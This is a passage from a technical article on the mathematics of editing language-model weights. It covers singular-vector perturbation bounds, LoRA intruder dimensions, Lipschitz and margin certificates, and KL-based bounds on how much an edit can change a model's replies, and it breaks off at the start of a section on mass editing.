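Here v̂₁ and û₁ are the leading input and output directions of the edited matrix, and the gap is the edited matrix's largest singular value minus the original matrix's second singular value. The bound applies to the rotation of both the input and output directions. Replacing the numerator with ‖ΔW‖₂ gives a simpler but weaker bound.

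In the running example the gap is 3.01 − 1 = 2.01, so the simpler version bounds the sine by 0.825/2.01 ≈ 0.41, an angle of 24 degrees. The true sines are about 0.10 on the output (left) side and 0.06 on the input (right) side, or 6 and 3.5 degrees. The bound is loose mostly because it uses the full norm of the edit, while the edit acts mainly on the second coordinate. The sharper version has a numerator of only 0.249, which lowers the bound to 0.12.

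Both versions need a singular value of the edited matrix. To get a guarantee from the original spectrum, an editor can combine Wedin with Weyl. The edited σ₁ is at least 3 − 0.825 = 2.175, so the gap is at least 1.175 and the sine at most 0.70. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a bound that uses only the original singular values. For the leading direction it reads

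sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖₂)‖ΔW‖₂ / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

In the running example this comes to 1.41. No sine exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous.

Better algebra cannot remove the need for a gap. Yu and colleagues give an example in which diag(3, 1) becomes diag(2 − ε, 2) for a tiny ε. The perturbation has norm 1 + ε, barely more than half the gap of 2, but the leading direction switches from the first coordinate to the second. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) points out that the bound is small only if the gap exceeds the perturbation by an order of magnitude. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) notes that in many applications the gap is smaller than the perturbation. Both papers obtain better bounds under extra assumptions, such as random noise added to low-rank data, but an edit computed to change one particular fact is not random noise.

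In the running example, the gap between the singular values of W becomes small if we replace W by diag(1.1, 1). With the same ΔW, the edited singular values are 1.82 and 1.09, and Wedin's bound is 0.825/0.817 ≈ 1.01, which is too large to rule out any rotation. The leading direction turns by 80 degrees on the input side and 84 degrees on the output side.

But ΔW has not changed, so the edit alters the layer's output for every key by the same amount as when W was diag(3, 1). A large rotation of the singular vectors is therefore not in itself a side effect. It may accompany damage, but establishing that requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

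### The strength at which a new leading direction appears

LoRA fine-tuning often changes a weight matrix's leading singular vectors abruptly. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA-tuned matrices contain "intruder dimensions", leading singular vectors that are nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of the original matrix. They found none after full fine-tuning. Changing the intruders' singular values restored the model's earlier behaviour, which suggests that intruders contribute to forgetting. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) works out how strong an update must be to create an intruder.

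Their starting point is exact. Write a rank-one update as θuvᵀ, with strength θ and unit vectors u and v, and suppose W has at least as many columns as rows. The symmetric matrix that has W in one off-diagonal block and Wᵀ in the other has eigenvalues ±σᵢ, and the update changes it by a matrix of rank two. A number λ that was not already a singular value then becomes one exactly when a two-by-two determinant vanishes, which works out to

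(X(λ) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(λ) Φᵥ(λ)

with

- Φᵤ(λ) = Σᵢ (uᵀuᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)
- Φᵥ(λ) = Σᵢ (vᵀvᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²) + ‖v⊥‖²/λ, where v⊥ is the part of v that W maps to zero
- X(λ) = Σᵢ (uᵀuᵢ)(vᵀvᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

Numerical analysts call this a secular equation. In the running example, θ ≈ 0.825, u = (0, 1) and v ≈ (0.24, 0.97). Both sides equal about 1.19 at λ ≈ 3.0104 and about 0.60 at λ ≈ 1.7938. These two values of λ are the singular values of the edited matrix. Xie and Alanwar found that the equation held to a relative error of about 0.001 on real LoRA adapters (the trained pairs B and A). The equation is not specific to LoRA, so it also applies to a ROME edit.

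Solving the equation requires the overlaps between the update and the singular vectors of W, which nobody knows before training the adapter. Xie and Alanwar therefore assume that u and v point in random directions. The squared overlaps then average out, the terms in X cancel, and only the spectrum of W remains:

D(λ) = 1/θ², with D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z] and φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Here p is the smaller dimension of W and c is its ratio to the larger one. Above σ₁, D falls steadily towards zero. A singular value can therefore separate from the top of the old spectrum only if 1/θ² is smaller than D just above σ₁, that is, if θ exceeds

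θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

for a point z₀ slightly above σ₁. If the adapter is multiplied by a factor s, with s = 1 its strength as trained, the predicted threshold is s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA)), where γ is LoRA's usual scaling constant.

The choice of z₀ matters because D is infinite at σ₁. Xie and Alanwar varied z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁. This changed θ̄ by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven models, and by 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. They fitted nothing to data, but their choice of z₀ can change a prediction by more than the factor of two that their main test allows.

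### Testing the threshold

Xie and Alanwar set their pass criteria in the analysis code before running the test. They used 18 adapters on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, a mixture-of-experts model (in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks) and Mamba, which has no attention layers. For each adapted matrix, they tried 25 strengths spanning a factor of 100 and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared. An intruder was any of the ten leading singular vectors whose cosine with every original singular vector was below 0.5. They ran 9,840 of these scans in total.

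The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82.2% of matrices, averaged over adapters, against a pass mark of 70%. Pooling the scans would have given a higher figure, because nearly two-thirds of them came from the mixture-of-experts model, which had the most accurate predictions, at 98% and 99%.

Simpler predictors put the 82% in perspective:

| Prediction of the threshold | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation with measured thresholds |
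|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar's law | 82% | 0.66 |
| Each adapter's own median threshold, for every matrix | 83% | None |
| Update strength equal to σ₁(W) | 71% | 0.72 |
| Average of two versions of the law | 98% | 0.83 |

An adapter's median threshold predicts as well as the law because thresholds within an adapter are similar, but finding the median takes a full set of scans. The law predicts the threshold from the spectrum of W and the size of the update. A rule of thumb from Shuttleworth and colleagues, which places the threshold where the update is as large as σ₁(W), is less accurate than the law but ranks the matrices slightly better.

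The last row uses the geometric mean of two thresholds, one calculated just above σ₁ and one just above the bulk of the spectrum after removing isolated large values. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their own results, which is normally a reason for doubt, but it then reached 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained.

The law also usually overestimated the strength at which real intruders appeared, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Most of this bias disappeared when the prediction used the update's measured overlaps and allowed any of its directions, not only the strongest, to cross first.

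Wedin's theorem did much worse. Xie and Alanwar planned to use it to bound the rotation of the leading singular vectors wherever the update was smaller than half the relevant gap. They required at least 30% of the scans to meet this condition, but none of the 9,840 did. They conclude that classical deterministic bounds are vacuous for LoRA. This is true of bounds on rotation, but Weyl's inequality and the bound ‖ΔWk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂‖k‖ still apply because they don't require a gap.

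### From intruders to forgetting

To test whether the threshold was related to behaviour, Xie and Alanwar strengthened 16 adapters step by step and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia text. Across adapters, the strength at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times its base value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold, and was typically 1.4 times that threshold. For one Llama adapter with a median threshold of 1.74, perplexity rose from 7.2 at the trained strength to 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. For a Qwen adapter with a threshold of 3.80, it rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range.

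The link was weaker in a second batch of models and settings. Perplexity crossed its cutoff at between 0.28 and 2.97 times the threshold, so some models lost performance well before most of their matrices had an intruder.

A larger update crosses more thresholds, but it also does more harm for other reasons. To isolate the effect of crossing thresholds, Xie and Alanwar strengthened either the matrices predicted to lie above their thresholds or those predicted to lie below, keeping the total Frobenius norm the same. On a Mistral adapter, strengthening the matrices above threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below raised it only to 39.

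This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because 221 of the 224 matrices the adapter changes were above threshold, so the test compared almost the entire network with three matrices. The split on Qwen was more balanced, with 143 matrices above threshold and 53 below, and perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69 respectively. The ratio between the two increases was also about 1.5 on Llama. Concentrating the same norm in fewer matrices pushes some of them over their own thresholds too, so these ratios may understate the effect of crossing the threshold. The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the threshold, such as their position in the network.

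A cleaner experiment applied artificial updates of equal norm to about 24 Qwen matrices. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at a median strength of 0.500, compared with the law's prediction of 0.5. Updates aligned with the leading singular vectors never produced any. Spreading a random update over 16 directions delayed the intruders by a factor of three. Full fine-tuning spread its updates over several hundred directions, and the strongest reached less than 1% of the threshold. These experiments explain when intruders form but did not measure forgetting.

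The threshold can also be used to limit updates during training. Xie and Alanwar used one constant from an earlier training run to cap each matrix's LoRA scaling so that the update would end at 70% of θ̄. On the most fragile Mistral adapter, this reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 and slightly improved performance on the training task. A uniform cap of the same average strength worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12. The benefit therefore came mostly from a weaker update overall, though the spectrum could be used to predict that Mistral needed a weaker update and Qwen did not.

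Xie and Alanwar trained their adapters on tasks such as mathematics and instruction following, and none of their experiments tested a factual edit. The random-direction assumption is doubtful for ROME, whose input direction C⁻¹k∗ is designed to favour directions in which ordinary keys usually have small components. The assumption is unnecessary for a ROME edit anyway, because u, v and θ are known and the exact equation gives the new singular values.

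### Are the dominant weight directions the fragile ones?

Whether a rotation does harm may depend on which singular directions turn. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's general abilities depend on the dominant singular directions of its weights, and that sequential editing destroys the model by corrupting those directions. They tested this on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B, measuring general ability with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

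Rebuilding the matrices from only their largest singular components, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values, recovered about 62.6% of the original performance. Some of that performance may come from guessing, because the tasks have only two or three possible answers.

Next they divided the singular directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum, and added random noise that acted on the input directions of one group at a time. The noise had the same Frobenius norm for every group. Noise on the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise on the bottom three had little effect.

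This comparison is unfair even though the noise has equal norm, because the top groups contain fewer directions, each with a larger singular value, so each direction receives more noise. The average formula tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) also suggests a simpler explanation. For random noise of norm ε on one group of input directions, the expected average squared change in the layer's output is ε² times the mean square of ordinary keys along those directions. If ordinary keys are larger along the dominant directions, noise there changes the output more, and the model's performance would drop more even if those directions had no special importance.

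A companion experiment mostly avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues added noise that acted on all the input directions but changed the output only along one group's output directions. The expected size of the output change was the same for every group, but noise on the dominant output directions again did the most damage. This is better evidence that later layers are sensitive to the direction of a change as well as its size. However, the experiment still confines the change to fewer directions for the top groups, and random noise is a poor model of an edit.

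Finally, they tracked the directions during real editing, applying 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. They measured the cosine between individual dominant singular vectors and the original ones, and the overall similarity between the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices. Individual vectors turned gradually and were nearly perpendicular to their original directions by round 20. By then, both editing success and general ability had collapsed. With AlphaEdit the process took longer, but after 10,000 edits the highest similarity between a tracked dominant vector and any original one was below 0.3.

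The timing does not establish that changes in the dominant singular directions caused the loss of performance. Performance began to fall rapidly after round 10, but the overall similarity dropped sharply only after about round 15. The updates had probably also become very large. In GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues recorded the norm of one edited matrix rising from 105.5 to 5,590 over 2,000 MEMIT edits, so the accumulated update must have been at least fifty times as large as the original matrix. An update of that size almost entirely determines the leading singular vectors. REVIVE, their filter that keeps updates away from the dominant directions, preserved general abilities far better, but it also prevented most of this growth, so its success does not show whether the growth or the change in directions caused the damage.

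### Or the directions in which hidden states barely vary?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, place the weak point at the other end of the spectrum, but for a different matrix. They collected the feed-forward output h for 100,000 text samples, subtracted the mean, and used the results as the columns of a matrix H. The singular vectors of H are the directions in which the model's hidden states vary. The root-mean-square variation along the k-th direction is σₖ/√n, where σₖ is now the k-th singular value of H and n is the number of samples.

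If an edit changes h by Δh, its component along that direction is cₖ = uₖᵀΔh. Ren and colleagues define the relative change as

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

An Rₖ of 1 means that the edit has moved the hidden state by as much as it normally varies in that direction. Ren and colleagues prove that changes of equal absolute size have a larger Rₖ where σₖ is smaller. This follows directly from the definition of Rₖ, and its importance depends on how much of a real edit is in the low-variance directions. They do not assume that edits favour these directions or that the directions carry meaning.

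The running example shows how differently the two approaches can judge an edit. Suppose that keys average zero, so that the original outputs have root-mean-square sizes of 3 and 0.5 along the two coordinates. ROME's edit changes only the second output coordinate. Compare it with an edit for the same key that makes the same change to the first coordinate instead, with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0):

| | Edit to second output coordinate | Edit to first output coordinate |
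|---|---|---|
| Average squared change in output | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest singular value of W (originally 3) | 3.01 | 3.31 |
| Sine of rotation, input side | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Sine of rotation, output side | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Change relative to normal variation | 89% | 15% |

The edit to the second coordinate barely affects the dominant weight direction, so it looks safe by Zhang and colleagues' criterion. By Ren and colleagues' criterion, it is the worse of the two edits because it shifts an output direction that normally varies little, by almost as much as that normal variation. Both findings could hold in a real model, since Zhang and colleagues compare weight changes of equal absolute size, while Ren and colleagues measure activation changes relative to normal variation.

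Ren and colleagues report that a single edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit gives Rₖ > 1 in at least 99.9% of the 4,096 directions in every layer listed. Taken literally, this result means that correcting one fact moved the hidden states by more than their normal variation in almost every direction, which is hard to reconcile with the minor side effects that Yang and colleagues found for single edits.

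The very large averages come from a single direction. In layer 15 after one AlphaEdit edit, the mean Rₖ was 20.9 and the maximum was 81,100. That direction accounts for about 95% of the total, and the other 4,095 average about 1.1. Rₖ does not increase steadily towards the low-variance end, although the theory might suggest that it would.

Other figures suggest that something besides the edits affected the measurements. The average size of Δh was identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in layers 10 to 30, although the three methods compute different updates. For MEMIT, the average fell from 9.00 in layer 30 to 0.03 in layer 31. Ren and colleagues also scored how well the leading 2,000 directions of H kept their orientation as AlphaEdit edits accumulated. The score was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two, 0.936 after three and 0.002 after four. It is hard to see how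 a second edit could restore orientations that the first had changed. Some inconsistency between the "before" and "after" runs would explain these results, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Comparing the unedited model with itself would be a simple check.

Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and report that larger values of Rₖ tend to accompany worse editing scores for some methods. They note that a large Rₖ does not by itself mean the model will fail, because the effect on its answers depends on how later layers process the change.

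## Carrying a bound from one layer to the model's answers

An edit to a middle layer changes an answer only if the later layers pass enough of the change on to the logits. When a model always outputs the highest-scoring token, the amount needed depends on the margin, the top logit's lead over the runner-up. If no logit moves by more than ε, the margin shrinks by at most 2ε, because the top logit can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. A token with a margin above 2ε therefore stays the same. To use this result, an editor has to derive ε from ΔWk, the change at the edited layer.

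### Why multiplying Lipschitz constants fails

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a matrix, it is the spectral norm. For ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. When one function follows another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A transformer block adds its result f(h) to the hidden state h, so if f has constant L, the function h + f(h) has a constant of at most 1 + L.

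Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, applies these rules to two versions of a model and proves the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Suppose that block i of the edited model differs from the original block by at most εᵢ on any input, and that both have a constant of at most Lᵢ. Let eᵢ be the distance between the two models' hidden states, over all tokens together, as they enter block i. By the triangle inequality,

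eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ + εᵢ

The first term is the difference from earlier blocks, magnified by block i, and the second is the difference that block i adds. If the edit changes only one block, the difference after the last block is at most the edited block's ε times the product of the constants of all later blocks.

This bound is correct but can be extremely loose. For example, if twenty matrices alternate between diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), each has norm 3, so the product of the norms is 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. But each matrix stretches the coordinate that its neighbours leave unchanged, so the whole sequence magnifies a change by only 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction that the next layer stretches most.

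The bound is even looser when each block adds its output to the hidden state. If f(h) = −h/2, then h + f(h) halves every change, but the rule gives a constant of 1.5. Over thirty such blocks, the rule allows changes to grow by a factor of about 190,000, when they actually shrink by a factor of about a billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to have known constants, calls the product estimate overly pessimistic for ordinary trained networks. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks.

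One response is to train a model so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants stays small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation, rescaled attention, and replaced h + f(h) with a weighted average of h and f(h), so that a block with constant 1 would not increase this product. They also capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. With a tight cap, a model with 145 million parameters had a bound of 10 but predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. With a cap loose enough to match the baseline's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

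If the constant from an edited layer to the logits were that large, the bound would guarantee that every logit stays within 1 of its old value only if the change at the layer were less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the bound is vacuous for any edit made at that precision.

Newhouse and colleagues believe that their model operates far from this worst case, because its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But small activations don't prove low sensitivity. Andric came closer to measuring sensitivity in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. He multiplied the feed-forward output of block 15 by 0.33, hoping to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. On the recorded prompts, the hidden state changed by at most 4.26 at that block and at most 42.23 at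 the end of the model, about ten times as much.

Andric's upper bounds for the five single blocks he listed ranged from 1.6 × 10⁵ to 6 × 10⁵. Six blocks follow block 15, and even six constants of 1.6 × 10⁵ multiply to more than 10³¹. The measured factor of ten is only a rough guide, since the two maxima may come from different prompts. It also comes from a full-rank edit (ΔW = −0.67W), whereas a rank-one edit moves the hidden state along a single line, and later layers might magnify that change more or less.

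### Attention has no global constant

The product rule needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention doesn't have one if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Attention replaces token xᵢ with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weight on xⱼ is proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ) for some learned number a. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain mean. The slope of the output with respect to xᵢ at that point is

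a·Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the N tokens. Moving the other tokens further apart makes this slope as large as one likes.

For example, let a = 1 and let the tokens be 0, 100 and −100. The output for the first token is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes the three exponents from zero to roughly 0, 1 and −1, and the output jumps to about 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input.

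A real model's vocabulary and maximum text length are finite, so its inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. On bounded inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. But that constant depends on the range of the inputs, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on it grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the text.

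*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for tokens of bounded size, the local Lipschitz constant of one attention layer is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and the size bound. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n. At that rate, making a text sixteen times as long would double the constant, while the bound would quadruple. The constant did grow as √n on artificial inputs, so no bound that covers all inputs can grow more slowly. Bounding the whole model still requires multiplying each attention layer's constant by those of the other layers.

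### How large a weight change must be to flip an answer

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, avoid the layer-by-layer product. They fix one input and treat the logits as a function of the model's weights θ. Suppose this function has Lipschitz constant L, and let γ be the margin of the original answer. Any weight change Δθ that flips the answer must then satisfy

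γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖₂

where ‖Δθ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. For an edit to one matrix, this is the Frobenius norm of ΔW.

To prove the theorem, let Δy be the vector of logit changes, t the original top token and w the token that replaces it. For w to overtake t, the difference Δy_w − Δy_t must be at least γ. The difference of two numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so γ ≤ √2‖Δy‖. The definition of L gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δθ‖₂. The theorem therefore guarantees that any edit with ‖ΔW‖_F < γ/(√2L) leaves the answer unchanged.

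In the running example, we can treat the two outputs of W as the logits of a two-token vocabulary. Changing this final matrix changes the logits by ΔWk, so L = ‖k‖. ROME's edit has norm 0.825. For the key (1, 0), the original logits are (3, 0), the margin is 3, and the right-hand side is √2 × 1 × 0.825 ≈ 1.17, so the answer cannot flip. For the key (0, 1), the logits are (0, 1) and the margin is 1, which is less than 1.17, so the theorem does not exclude a flip. In fact, the edit changes the logits to (0, 1.8), which increases the margin.

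Brau and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for changes to the input and stress that a prediction it certifies as stable may still be wrong. Stability is the relevant property if any unintended change counts as a side effect.

When the edited matrix lies deeper in the model, L depends on everything after it. For a network with no nonlinearities, Evans and Tanner take the spectral norm of the product of the later matrices and multiply it by ‖k‖. In the alternating example above, this gives a factor of 59,049 instead of 3.5 billion. Evans and Tanner tested the bound on a ten-layer linear network by retraining one layer at a time until a chosen training point changed class. The weight changes were always larger than the bound required, and they varied from layer to layer in a similar way to the bound.

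For larger networks, they estimated L from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. One test used ResNet18, an image classifier, and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. For a single image with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564, the results were:

| Share of weights removed | Largest margin change the bound allows | Margin after pruning |
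|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10%, the bound allows a change smaller than the margin, so this estimate rules out a flip. The answer flipped at 17%, where the bound allowed a change almost 29 times the original margin. The two percentages are close only because the size of the weight change rises steeply between them.

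They also tested how far they could reduce the rank of a weight matrix in the language model Phi-2, from its full 2,560, without changing the model's outputs on a set of validation samples. The bound gave a safe rank of about 2,100. A first-order approximation, which replaces the later layers with their Jacobian and solves for the smallest weight change that alters the output, gave about 1,900. The bound is more cautious than the approximation, as it should be, and the small gap between them is a great improvement on 10²⁶⁴. The first-order approximation also indicated that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones.

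The theorem needs a constant that holds for every weight change up to the size in question, but the Jacobian gives only the slope at the original weights, so these figures are not full certificates. For example, the function w² has zero slope at w = 0, so a local estimate there would predict no effect from any change, yet moving w to 1 changes the function by 1. A full certificate would need an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm at all the weights between the original and the edited ones.

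The numerical method can also underestimate L, which would make the bound too small. Evans and Tanner used power iteration, which repeatedly improves a trial direction and measures how much the Jacobian stretches it. The Jacobian can't stretch any direction by more than the true maximum, so the estimate approaches L from below, apart from rounding and approximation errors. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.2%, which suggests that this error was small. Nobody measured the error from using one point, which could be much larger.

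Once an editor has computed ΔW, they can check a known prompt without the theorem by running the original and edited models on it and comparing the answers. The theorem is more useful before the edit exists, for choosing a layer or setting a limit on the edit's norm.

### Certificates for chosen prompts

Another approach is to list the prompts that matter and build their margins into the edit. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for DistilBERT and BERT, two older models used here as binary text classifiers. The edit is a rank-two change to the layer just before the final classifier. The method takes a repair set of misclassified inputs and a "remain set" of inputs whose answers must stay the same.

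Near the current weights, the margin of an input with key k changes by approximately

gᵀΔWk

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the edited layer's output. This is linear in ΔW, so Hsu and colleagues can look for the smallest rank-two change that gives every repair input a margin of at least 1.0 and every remain input a margin of at least 0.3. That is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. After each solution they recompute the gradients and solve again, until all the repair inputs reach their target in the real network.

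All the repaired inputs necessarily met the target, because the algorithm stops only when they do. The remain inputs all kept their answers. On the sentiment task, 2 of 800 in DistilBERT and 14 of 800 in BERT ended slightly below the margin of 0.3, because the program constrains only the linear approximation. The certificate therefore depends on the final check of the real network.

It doesn't extend to inputs outside the two lists. On held-out inputs that the models had all classified correctly before the repair, accuracy fell to 91.4% and 92.7% on the sentiment task and to 83.8% and 86.2% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy depended heavily on the size of the remain set. In DistilBERT on the sentiment task, it was 52.9% with 50 inputs, 91.4% with 800 and 95.8% with 2,400. With no remain set, the edit still repaired every listed failure, but held-out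 accuracy was 0.8%.

WARP's third guarantee uses a Lipschitz constant to cover changes to the repaired layer's input, k, after the edit is in place. Only two matrices lie between k and the logits, so the product of their norms stays manageable. Each repaired input gets a radius equal to its margin divided by twice this product, and no change to k within that radius can flip the answer. The radius does not cover changes to the weights, such as a second edit to the same layer.

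When Hsu and colleagues added random changes to k, labels typically first flipped at 25 times the certified radius in DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times in BERT. They conclude that the bound is conservative by those factors, but random tests probably exaggerate how conservative it is. In 768 dimensions, a random change has on average only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so it would usually need to be many times longer than the worst-case change to flip a label, even if the bound were exact.

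Andric's BlockCert also works from listed prompts, but it certifies hidden states instead of margins. For each block, it stores a file with the largest error over the recorded prompts, along with digital fingerprints of the weights and data, so that anyone can rerun the calculation. The composition theorem requires error limits that hold for all inputs, but Andric uses the measured maxima instead and says the resulting certificates are evidence only about the recorded prompts.

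A bound on how far an edit moves hidden states still has to be converted into a bound on how much the model's answers change. Andric copied TinyLlama's blocks into a separate implementation without changing any weights. With some blocks replaced, numerical differences moved hidden states by up to 2.13, but replacing every block changed the perplexity on ten difficult prompts by only 0.00006, from a baseline of 253.16.

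| | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Tanner | The smallest weight change that could flip one input's answer | The slope at the original weights holding for the whole change |
| WARP, margins | Loss of the correct answer on listed inputs | A final check of the edited network |
| WARP, radius | Changes to the repaired layer's input | The norms of two matrices |
| BlockCert | Changes in hidden states on recorded prompts | Measured errors and a finite constant for every block |

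### From logits to whole replies

Margins are a poor measure of how an edit affects long replies. Language models usually sample tokens from their softmax probabilities, so an edit can make a reply more likely without reversing any margin. The KL divergence captures such changes because it compares the whole output distributions, and a bound on the change in the logits gives a bound on the KL.

Let P be the original distribution over the next token and P∗ the edited one. Suppose the edit adds d(w) to the logit of token w, with every d(w) between −ε and ε. Writing E for an average under P, the softmax formula gives P∗(w) = P(w)e^{d(w)}/E[e^d], and therefore

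KL(P‖P∗) = log E[e^d] − E[d]

To bound the right-hand side, apply the edit gradually. Let ψ(s) = log E[e^{sd}], where s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the edited one. Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[d], so the KL is ψ(1) − ψ(0) − ψ′(0), the error made by extending ψ in a straight line from its starting point. By Taylor's theorem, this error is at most half the largest value of ψ″ along the way. The second derivative ψ″(s) is the variance of d under the partly edited model, and a quantity confined between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε². Hence

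KL(P‖P∗) ≤ ε²/2

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities, so ε can be half the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. In the earlier example, where an edit about the Louvre made a model place the Eiffel Tower in "Vatican", the three logits changed by 0, 1 and 7, so ε is 3.5 and the bound on the KL divergence is 6.1. If those three tokens were the whole vocabulary, the actual KL divergence would be 1.29.

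For a reply of T tokens, the total KL is the sum of the KLs at each position, averaged over the texts that the original model would write up to that point. If the limit ε holds in every context, each position contributes at most ε²/2, and the total is at most Tε²/2. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any behaviour A that one can recognise from the reply:

|P(A) − P∗(A)| ≤ √(KL/2) ≤ ε√T/2

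With ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the KL divergence is at most 1,000 × 0.0001/2 = 0.05, so the probability of any behaviour, tested or not, changes by at most √0.025 ≈ 0.158.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, it becomes vacuous at ε ≈ 0.063, a change in the logits that would hardly affect any single token. It is also weak for rare behaviours. If the original model does something in one reply out of 1,000, Pinsker's inequality limits the edited model only to 159 in 1,000. Directly comparing the probabilities that the behaviour does or does not occur gives a tighter limit of about 53 in 1,000, still a fifty-fold increase.

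### Sampling the divergence

The derivation needs an ε that holds in every context, and the available Lipschitz constants are far too large to supply one. But the formula for whole replies needs only the KL, which an editor can estimate by sampling. The editor draws prompts from the expected use of the model and lets the original model write the replies. The editor then runs both models on the same text and computes the KL between their next-token distributions at every token. Adding these values over each reply and averaging the totals over many replies gives an unbiased estimate of the average KL per reply.

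This calculation needs no Lipschitz constant, and attention causes no difficulty. Unlike the worst-case bound, sampling also gives little weight to tokens that hardly matter. Suppose an edit raises the logit of one token by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The worst-case bound is 2.5²/2 ≈ 3.1. If the token's original probability was one in a million, its new probability is only about 0.00015, and the actual KL is about 0.00014.

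Pinsker's inequality also applies to averages over the prompts, so the average change in a behaviour's probability is at most √(K/2), where K is the average KL. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured an average first-token KL of 0.43 after mass editing. This allows the probability of any given set of first tokens to change by up to 0.46 on average, which is too much to be reassuring even before considering the rest of the reply.

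With sampling, the editor loses the guarantee for individual prompts. If an edit badly damages one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of the damaged ones. Because the KL has no upper limit, a few missed prompts could dominate the true average, and a low sample average cannot rule this out without a further assumption about how large the KL can get. The estimate also applies only to the edit the editor tested and to prompts like those in the sample.

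Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, make a similar substitution when training models for multiple-choice tasks. Their theory requires that small random weight changes almost never move any logit by more than a set amount, and their training penalises an average KL as a practical proxy. They also warn that averages can hide predictions that are still correct but close to flipping. An editor can look for these by recording the margin and KL for every sampled token and examining the worst cases as well as the mean.

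## Measuring the damage from mass and sequential editing

None of the bounds so far predicts how many edits a model can take before it stops working, so researchers have tested this by editing models until they failed. Some models failed after a single edit, and others still worked after 10,000. The number depends on the model, the editing method, and whether the edits are applied all at once or one after another.

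### Gradual and then sudden forgetting

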